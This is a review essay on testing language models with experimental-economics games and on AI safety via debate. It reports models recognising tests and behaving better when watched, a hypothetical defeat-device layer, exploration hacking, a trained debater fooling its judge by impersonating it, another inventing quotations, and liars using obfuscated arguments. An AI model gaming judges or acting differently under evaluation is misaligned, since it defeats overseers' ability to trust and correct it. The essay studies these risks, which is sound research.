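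Rewards used in training can shape strategic behaviour in programs simpler than language models. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing programs, trained by reinforcement learning, learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The language-model experiments described below instead use prompts or training on worked examples, so they are weak evidence of how a language model would behave after many rounds of training on a game's payoffs.

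### How the experimenter asks

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found little agreement about procedure. Four described a hypothetical payment to the model, two did so only for some tasks, and six did not. In one experiment, a model replied that it could not "accept tokens as payment".

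They then tested four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first experiment each model divided 100 points 25 times, either between two accounts, one of which would pay out at random, or between itself and another player. The rates at which points turned into earnings changed each time. Wang and colleagues scored the choices for consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could account for all 25. They ran each condition 100 times. These are the average scores for the two accounts:

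| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

People average between 0.88 and 0.98 on similar tasks. The larger models scored higher than that in every question format, while the smaller ones became much less consistent when the format changed. But a high score does not show that a model responds to payoffs. A player who ignored the rates and always put 50 points in each account would also score 1, because that choice is optimal for someone whose utility is the product of the two amounts. Removing the hypothetical payment did not substantially change any model's score, and Qwen became less consistent as the hypothetical stakes rose.

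The second experiment covered five decisions, which were giving in the dictator game, proposing and responding in the ultimatum game, contributing to a common fund, and gambling. The format mattered for the large models too. Offering a list of options, instead of letting the model write any number, significantly changed 11 of the 20 average choices (four models, five decisions). Assigning the model a persona, such as an elderly person or an economist, changed 100 of 280. Wang and colleagues suggest that a list of options may trigger something the model has memorised or reveal what the experiment is about. They recommend open answers, no persona and one question at a time. This makes experiments easier to compare, but it doesn't establish which format brings out a model's real preferences, or whether the model has any that don't depend on the format.

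Two teams did find a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which strongly avoided being ahead of the other player and hardly responded to being behind. In the baseline version of one experiment, it always gave away exactly half of $100 in the dictator game, and as a responder it was always willing to accept $1. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving half requires a dislike of being ahead (*b*) of at least 0.5, while accepting 1% requires a dislike of being behind (*a*) of no more than about 0.01. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that in people *a* is at least as large as *b*. Lu and colleagues, using different games and an earlier version of GPT-4o, estimated *a* at 0.04 and *b* at 0.61. For people, the same method gives 0.16 and 0.24. Training a model to be helpful to its users could plausibly produce this pattern, though neither experiment tested that.

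### Models in standard games

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, under 360 combinations of settings. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In Nagel's guessing game, where the target is two thirds of the average, guesses mostly fell as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as if larger models reasoned more steps ahead. But the largest model guessed 44.4 at every setting of randomness. No level in the standard level-k model makes that guess, which equals 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after ruling out impossible targets twice. One of the smaller models guessed about 0.9, near the equilibrium, when Teo stored each parameter in four bits, and about 44.5, far from it, when Teo used eight. Human experiments have no equivalent of this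 setting.

Teo also ran a ten-round common-fund game in groups of four, with 20 tokens per player in each round. In the human data used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, whatever the size of the model. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain than when it was known, but it almost always kept contributing in a round the prompt had announced as the last. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for a type of game instead of working through the particular game.

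The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. A generous player could reason correctly and still contribute in the last round. The players may also have had little reason to change, because each group consisted of copies of one model. People often contribute less after seeing others do so, but copies that all contribute alike never see anyone contribute less. Teo also acknowledges a larger 2026 comparison by Affonso, in which 25 models switched to defecting in the last round of finite games, and thinks those models were probably above the size at which backward induction appears.

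Stronger models can adapt within a game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 411 people with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, playing each move a third of the time, but these programs followed patterns, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's previous move. A player who spots a pattern that the program follows 90% of the time can win about nine rounds in ten.

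The frontier models won more often than people did, and against more complex opponents. To find out why, the researchers searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve programs. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned from past rewards and tracked the opponent's habits. Gemini's program tracked those habits in more detail and also took account of what other moves would have earned. The researchers caution that a program can predict behaviour well without matching the process that produces it.

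Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, used five small open models and 100 rounds. The payoffs were 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defected. Rescaled, this is the game that Roth and Murnighan used in 1978. In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models did not respond in this way:

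| Player | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

The models were instructed to choose only to maximise their total points. Qwen earned 300 points with changing partners. These partners cooperated in every round and had no memory, so always defecting would have earned 400. The figures are rough because each seems to come from a single run of 100 rounds. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which could have changed its choices.

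The results of these experiments vary too much to support a general claim that language models are more cooperative than people or less able to adapt. The small Qwen and Gemma models cooperate when doing so loses them points, while o3-mini hardly ever cooperates. Teo's models barely adjust as a game unfolds, whereas Gemini would probably learn from the same game. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the models' size and training, but the games and prompts also differ. Newer models have since overtaken even the strongest of these. Experimenters testing a theory therefore have to name the model and version they used.

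### Training on a utility function

If prompts give too little control and existing preferences are unsuitable, an experimenter can try to install a preference. Lu and colleagues did this by supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of prompts with the desired answers. They computed the answers from this utility function:

*U* = (1 − κ) × (average payoff, given beliefs about the other player) + κ × (average payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

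A self-interested player has κ = 0. Lu and colleagues also trained a "moral" version with κ = ½, which gives equal weight to self-interest and to what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

One of their training games pays 81 each for mutual cooperation and 38 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the other 34. The player is equally likely to move first or second, and expects others to behave as people did in the earlier experiment: 33% cooperate when moving first, 28% after seeing cooperation and 11% after seeing defection. Two strategies then compare as follows:

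| Strategy | Average payoff, given beliefs | Payoff if both players use it | *U* with κ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when first, always defect when second | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate when first, copy the other player when second | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

The self-interested player should use the first strategy, and the moral player should use the second. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each version of GPT-4o on 400 such games, with the reasoning written out.

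In new prisoner's dilemmas, the model cooperated 98% of the time as second player before fine-tuning, but the self-interested version never did. As first player, the self-interested version always cooperated, even when defecting had a higher expected payoff under its stated beliefs. In one game, the expected payoff was about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting.

The training carried over less well to other games. In the ultimatum game, the self-interested version could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. It rejected every time, although GPT-4o had accepted 54% of such offers before training. In the trust game, where one player decides whether to return money that the other has invested, it returned the money 55% of the time, although keeping it always paid more. So the model had learned to imitate self-interest in one type of game, but not to pursue its own payoff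 in general.

Lu and colleagues also tested the models outside standard laboratory games. Two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The equilibrium price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt emphasised long-run profit, the original GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the self-interested version 1.73 and the moral version 1.64. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44. The order was the same under both prompts, but Lu and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and the prompt changed prices at least as much as the fine-tuning did.

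Lu and colleagues also asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy one was 20 out of 100 with a family member on board and 87.5 with a coworker. They interpret this as self-interest, but self-interest can't easily explain why its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers was 0 with a family member on board.

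The largest change was in a safety test. Chen, Hansen and Lu report in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that the moral version's score for resisting prompts designed to get round its safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84. The utility function doesn't obviously explain this increase. The examples also taught the model to reason carefully before answering, so a useful comparison would be a model fine-tuned on worked examples unrelated to morality.

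### Certifying models by their choices

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use this kind of measurement. An independent evaluator would have a model play standard games, estimate its utility function and compare it with those of people. The developer could fine-tune the model towards a chosen utility function. The evaluator would then test the model in new situations and certify it for a particular use, prompt and set of tools. Changing any of these would require a new test. Developers whose models passed, and who disclosed enough about how they were trained, would have some legal protection if the model later caused harm. Alternatively, insurers might require a certificate before providing coverage.

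The proposal would let an evaluator test a model without seeing its parameters or training data. It would also show how models behave when their interests conflict with others', which tests of single answers to a single user can't show. A number such as *b* is also easier to argue about in public than a general promise of fairness.

The measurements do not yet seem stable enough to support legal protection. Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's dislike of being behind at 0.18, close to the human figure, but it is 0.04 in the February 2026 version of the underlying paper. They also say the self-interested version of the model settles at the monopoly price, which doesn't match its average of 1.73 in the February paper. They cite a 2025 version of the research, which may explain the differences, but certificates based on the two versions would have described noticeably different players.

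Lu and colleagues also call the baseline results robust to wording, but one comparison in the 2026 paper contradicts this. With the instructions written for human players, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time with a player who had just defected. With Lu and colleagues' reworded instructions for the same games, it did so 2% of the time. They describe the estimated numbers as summaries of behaviour within an assumed formula, not as the model's true preferences. An evaluator should therefore rely less on the estimates than on whether they predict choices in games not used to produce them. The self-interested version's refusals in the ultimatum game suggest that the estimates may not predict such choices.

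### Games the model has read about

Most human participants had never heard of the game, though some, probably including the two men who played Dresher and Flood's game in 1950, knew the theory being tested. A language model's training data probably includes textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma, reports of the experiments and advice on how to win.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that in famous games models retrieve the published solution instead of computing it, and so should play close to the theoretical prediction. This fits some evidence from the two-thirds guessing game, where one set of frontier models guessed around 18, compared with about 37 for people. But in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect, Teo's review of earlier experiments includes GPT-3.5 cooperating 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Memory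 could still be responsible, since much of what people write about the prisoner's dilemma praises cooperation, but then the idea would fit both cooperation and defection.

To disguise the game, Gao and Raffo called the actions blue and yellow and never mentioned prisoners. Most of their models still cooperated far more than people. The experiment had no undisguised version for comparison, so we can't tell whether the disguise had any effect. Teo proposes checking whether a model's behaviour stays the same when the game is paraphrased. This is a sensible check, but its results can be hard to interpret, as the change from 95% to 2% in Lu and colleagues' experiment shows. The model may have recalled different things, or it may have misunderstood one set of instructions.

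Changing the payoffs while keeping the familiar wording would be more informative. In Gao and Raffo's game, lowering the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 4 points to 2 would make cooperation the best reply to cooperation. A model should respond to this change only if it works from the numbers instead of repeating the standard answer. Experimenters can generate as many of these variants as they like, few of which will have appeared in any book.

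### Knowing that it is a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in an experiment. Chen and colleagues consider a firm that adds a layer to its model to detect standard games and play them fairly. To make detection harder, they would draw payoffs and stories from a very large set, and they note that evaluators can spot a model that plays "fair" whatever the payoffs. They also want the law to treat such a layer like a defeat device, the hidden software that lets a car pass an emissions test. That might deter firms from building one deliberately, but it would not help if a model had learned to recognise tests during ordinary training, without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues do not measure how often models recognise their games as tests.

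Experimenters sometimes have to tell a model that it is being tested. GPT-4o often refused to answer questions about self-driving cars until Lu and colleagues added a statement that the scenarios were hypothetical research and could cause no real harm. Its answers are therefore evidence of what it does when told that nothing is at stake.

Economists avoid deceiving players mainly because players who doubt the payoff table may ignore it, and because deception makes volunteers suspicious in later experiments. The second reason is weaker for language models, because a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember earlier experiments. Later models may still learn about those experiments from published reports. Some experimenters routinely tell models things that are false, such as that they are human.

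The first reason still applies, but honesty solves less of the problem than it does with people. Human players always know they are in an experiment, but a theory of games should hold there as well as anywhere else, so they only have to believe the payoffs. Alignment researchers usually want to know how a model behaves outside tests, so the main doubt is whether the model meets Smith's condition of parallelism, that behaviour in the laboratory also occurs elsewhere. Suspicion may also bias the results in one direction. A doubtful human player mostly becomes careless or stingy, whereas a model that has learned to do well in evaluations may behave better than it otherwise would, and so look safer than it is.

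Eckel and Wilson avoided deception by telling players that some opponents were simulated, which suggests a partial remedy. An experimenter could truthfully tell a pricing model that some of its prices will take effect and others are tests, without saying which. If the tests look like the real cases, the model would then have a reason to treat every decision as possibly real. But the experimenter must be willing to carry out the real decisions, so this method can't be used for the most dangerous ones.

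## Testing debate, an alignment proposal built as a game

Most experiments on language models as players use games that economists invented for people. Alignment researchers invented the game of debate for AI systems, and chose rules that they hoped would make honest answers an equilibrium. Auction designers similarly look for rules under which self-interested bidders produce a good result. Researchers can therefore test debate much as economists test an auction, by running the game and checking what the players do.

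### The game and its claimed equilibrium

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

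The proposal's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are good at foreseeing objections, that line is evidence about how the others would have gone, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence about which is better.

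Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that training a system against itself can reach something close to an equilibrium, and that the resulting system will be about as capable as one trained without safety measures.

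A simplified version of debate shows what the first hope depends on. Suppose each debater either tells the truth or lies, and an honest debater beats a liar with probability *h*. If both are honest or both lie, each wins half the time. The table gives each debater's chance of winning, with the first debater's listed first.

| | Second debater honest | Second debater lies |
|---|---|---|
| **First debater honest** | ½, ½ | *h*, 1 − *h* |
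| **First debater lies** | 1 − *h*, *h* | ½, ½ |

Whatever the other debater does, honesty is the better choice if *h* is above one half and lying is better if it is below, so the equilibrium depends on the judge. The incentive is weak when *h* is close to one half. At *h* = 0.55, a debater who switches from lying to honesty gains only five percentage points. Siegel and Fouraker's first bargaining tables had the same weakness, since a player lost very little by missing the predicted choice. *h* also falls as liars improve, so an experimenter needs to measure it against the best liar available.

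Irving and colleagues also showed that, with perfect debaters and a judge who can do only quick calculations, debate could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. She then splits her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob says which one, Alice splits that count in the same way, and so on. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

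Their one reported experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters could see the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The honest debater won for 88.9% of the images, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a claim in advance, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels.

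The debaters chose their pixels by searching ahead through possible moves, with full access to the judge. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that honesty wins this game when both sides play well, but it did not test whether training would teach debaters to play well. The debaters also could not make up pixels, as they could make up facts in a debate using words.

### People in place of AI systems

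Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed testing debate with people as both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. They worried mainly about the judge. A judge who is biased but willing to listen might reach better answers through debate than alone, while one who enjoys having their prejudices confirmed might do worse, because the debaters would learn to confirm them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate improves judgment above some threshold of ability and worsens it below, but they did not know which side people are on.

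They listed nine requirements for a good test question. The experimenter must know the right answer, as Smith did when he tested markets, to tell whether the debate reached it. The judge must not know it, and the wrong answer must be plausible, because otherwise the judge could choose correctly without the debate. The debaters must know more than the judge, and a full proof must be too long for one side to write out. The judge also needs some facts to check, so the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not be a useful question.

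These questions are substitutes for the ones that matter, whose answers nobody knows. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenter can check and moving gradually towards harder ones about values. Success on the checkable questions may not carry over to the questions about values.

Inexperienced traders can make a sound theory of markets look bad. Inexperience can also make a flawed debate design look sound, because most people are poor liars and the honest side may win for that reason alone. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to practise against each other and experimenters to select those who won most often, though someone might still find a better way to lie later.

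Their informal trials turned up other problems. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. A judge could spoil the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for an honest person but hard for a liar, who has to invent them. An AI system might not find this hard. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

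### Debate against a single adviser

Most early experiments with language used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a long passage, and the judge had to answer a question about it. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the first of these, in 2022, used debates of only one or two turns and did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. Later experiments did better when the judge could not see the passage. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

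To test whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues. The experimenter assigns a single adviser an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask the adviser questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in three sets of experiments were less accurate with such an adviser than with a debate. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

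The baseline is rather harsh, because a judge who always believes the adviser will be right 50% of the time, however much the adviser knows. If the adviser could choose which answer to defend and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses an adviser who argues for its own answer. This comparison is fairer if the main worry is honest error. If the worry is that a system may deliberately mislead its judge, an adviser who sometimes argues for a falsehood is more relevant, though it need not do so exactly half the time.

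Elasky and colleagues also reinterpret debate's early successes. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, so some of it probably came from debaters finding quotations, not from judges reasoning better. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more", which made experiments possible before AI systems were more capable than their judges. But lacking evidence is a different problem for a judge from having all the evidence and being unable to follow the argument.

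### Judges who can see the evidence

More recent experiments pair strong debaters with weaker judges and withhold only the answer from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true claim and another for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged one debate and gave an answer before and after it.

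Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that heard from a single adviser, accuracy stayed roughly the same, going from 51% to 49%. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it finished about nine points higher. Judges did best when they saw a debate in groups and then took a weighted vote, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that nobody had debated. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the correction spreads to other beliefs.

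In terms of the simple game, the honest side won about 58% of the time, slightly more than half, although nobody had trained these debaters to win. Results with AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. In most other settings, it produced no gain comparable to the one for human judges.

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge did clearly better with a critic than with the proposer alone, by up to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

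The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no difference. This counts slightly against a theory that relies on back-and-forth to expose lies, although the debaters here had not learned to use it.

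Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, changed the game instead. In their version of debate, two AI advisers defend their first answers for five turns. In "disagreement resolution", they look for the exact point on which they differ and may change their minds. Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult exam questions on which the advisers had disagreed and one of them was right. These are the averages:

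| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after hearing both advisers separately | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers by coin toss, and worse than letting the advisers make their cases separately. Disagreement resolution beat both, but a judge who always accepted the stronger adviser's answer would have done slightly better. The judge also contributed little. When the advisers reached agreement, one of the judge models accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

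Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and generally reason reliably, which removes the problem debate was meant to solve. If a dishonest adviser could persuade the other, this judge would almost certainly accept the answer they agreed on. The result is good evidence that cooperative models find the truth more easily when they are allowed to concede a point, but much weaker evidence about models with a reason to deceive.

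### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The example of counting primes assumes that Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the 2018 theory let the honest debater carry out an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Under realistic limits, a liar can win with an argument whose flaw neither debater can find, even if both know it has one. Beth Barnes called this an obfuscated argument in 2020.

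Suppose *N* is the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows that *N* isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent has to challenge one but can only guess which is false, and so picks a true claim nine times out of ten.

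Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different game, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The players are a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that is more likely the more closely the two agree.
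2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they don't match the estimator's earlier number, and the prover named the right direction, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount.
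5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, a human judges one simple claim, and that verdict takes the place of the implied probability.

For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance. The prover says this is too high and splits the claim into two parts that must both be true. If the estimator now gives each part an independent 80% chance, the whole claim has only a 64% chance. The prover gains the difference, 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26, on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. The weights increase each round, so contradicting the human at the end carries the largest penalty.

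In the example with *N*, the estimator can reply that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If the human could check the chosen claim immediately, a prover who always said 90% was too low would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, averaging zero, and so would no longer benefit from hiding the flaw.

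This protection also lets the estimator defeat a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its steps, so the theory requires arguments to be stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The conclusion that most studies support it would still hold if a sixth of all the studies had serious flaws, and here ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. The game rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

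Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will answer almost every question correctly if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its arguments are stable. This holds in any approximate equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds, and the estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover. But the guaranteed reward for an honest prover is only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* measures how many times the argument is broken down. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1/256, while a mistake in the last round can mean a loss of up to 1. The prover therefore has only a small incentive to give the right main answer, and errors by the human judge could easily outweigh it during training.

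### An equilibrium that training has to reach

A proof about equilibrium is useful for safety only if training gets there. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make this explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The argument has four main claims:

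- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Its error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim is much stronger than saying that training has levelled off. If a system has stopped improving, small changes to its strategy probably don't help, but a very different strategy still might. Buhl and colleagues are particularly worried about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible at present.

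One of their suggestions is to hold one debater fixed and keep training the other to beat it, which is very close to an economist's test of equilibrium. If the second debater's reward rises a lot, the pair had not reached an equilibrium.

### Training small models on the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using the 2025 version of the theory. That version defined stability incorrectly, an error that three members of Brown-Cohen's team later corrected. The players were two copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. They debated questions with known answers about long reading passages, and two stronger AI models replaced the human judge.

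Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned after every iteration, and its penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the true answer (1 or 0). The prover learned by reinforcement only after every fifth iteration, so it was updated at most 20 times.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its penalties stayed erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a later run with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything an estimate close to 50%. Training an eight-billion-parameter model for four days gave similarly poor results.

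In Guan and Hou's experiment, the prover's behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model, which suggests that it had not converged on any strategy. Yet Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the players converge on degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. They did not measure obfuscation, the problem this version of debate was designed to solve.

### Theory or training

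The experiment clearly illustrates the difficulty with auxiliary assumptions. Together, the theory and the assumptions about the models, rewards and training predict honest answers. The answers were not reliably honest, so the theory or at least one assumption was wrong. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than an artefact of scale. Yet they also list the small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among its likely causes, and they say the result does not refute the theory.

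The second view fits their evidence better. The theorem describes what happens in equilibrium, and there is no reason to think that a prover that has barely changed from its starting point has reached one. The game also differed slightly from the theoretical one, in which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Here the estimator learned from a separate penalty. The incoherent subclaims also violated the theorem's conditions. But the hope that a short run of ordinary training on small models would be enough did fail.

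A simple control could show whether the training works at all. The experimenter would fix the estimator at 50% for every claim and use claims that a program can check, such as sums. A prover that knows whether a claim is true can earn 0.5 every time by saying that the estimate is too low for a true claim and too high for a false one. If the prover doesn't learn to do this, the experimenter has learned nothing about equilibrium. The experimenter would then change the number of updates, the size of the model and the noise in the reward, one at a time, until the prover learns.

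It would make sense only then to train both players together, and afterwards to freeze each in turn while the other keeps learning. If one of them can still gain, the training stopped short of equilibrium. If neither can gain and the prover still gives false answers, one of the theorem's conditions must fail in that setting, since the theorem itself is proved. Perhaps the arguments are unstable, or the prover doesn't know the answers to its own subclaims.

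Guan and Hou propose a similar sequence. They would first make the judge's verdicts reliable, then collect coherent subclaims, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. Only later would they train the estimator and prover together, with many estimator updates for each prover update. Finally, they would run tests with deliberately hidden flaws.

### A larger training run

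Kenton and colleagues got much better results from a simpler game. One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

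Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly nine in ten of her answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another player. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The higher peak is a modest gain. It is more useful that accuracy did not collapse, because in real use nobody would have the correct answers needed to know when to stop training.

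The experiment also shows that rewards can control what a language model does in a game, which experiments with prompts had left in doubt. Some versions of Alice were told to give wrong answers, but training taught them to ignore this, and their accuracy reached about the same peak. Bob's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward came only from verdicts against Alice, so by the end he rarely conceded anything.

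Irving and colleagues hoped for an equilibrium in which both sides try to tell the truth, but Bob picked at the wording of problems and, when the judge was especially weak, invented quotations. He did this because admitting that Alice was right earned him nothing. In the 2018 game, however, both debaters may defend the same answer, so Bob's dishonesty doesn't refute the original claim. It does show that a debate can improve the answers without making both debaters honest.

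The researchers also had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms. In early trials without a limit, he wrote long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kalisch and his colleagues had restricted bargaining in their games for a similar reason, to get a game they could analyse. The drawback is also similar, because a short criticism may leave out the explanation that the judge needs. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, training on debate will usually teach the players to exploit the judge.

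We can't conclude that Guan and Hou's models failed because they were too small. Kenton and colleagues used larger models, but also a different game, subject and training method. To find out how much size matters, someone would have to run one of the two games with models of several sizes and keep everything else the same.

### What debate researchers could still borrow

Debate researchers already use several of the economists' methods. They ask questions with known answers, include baselines, and sometimes train the players before measuring what they do. Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the players had stopped improving. Two players who improve at the same speed can keep a steady win rate, so the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Neither player seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training.

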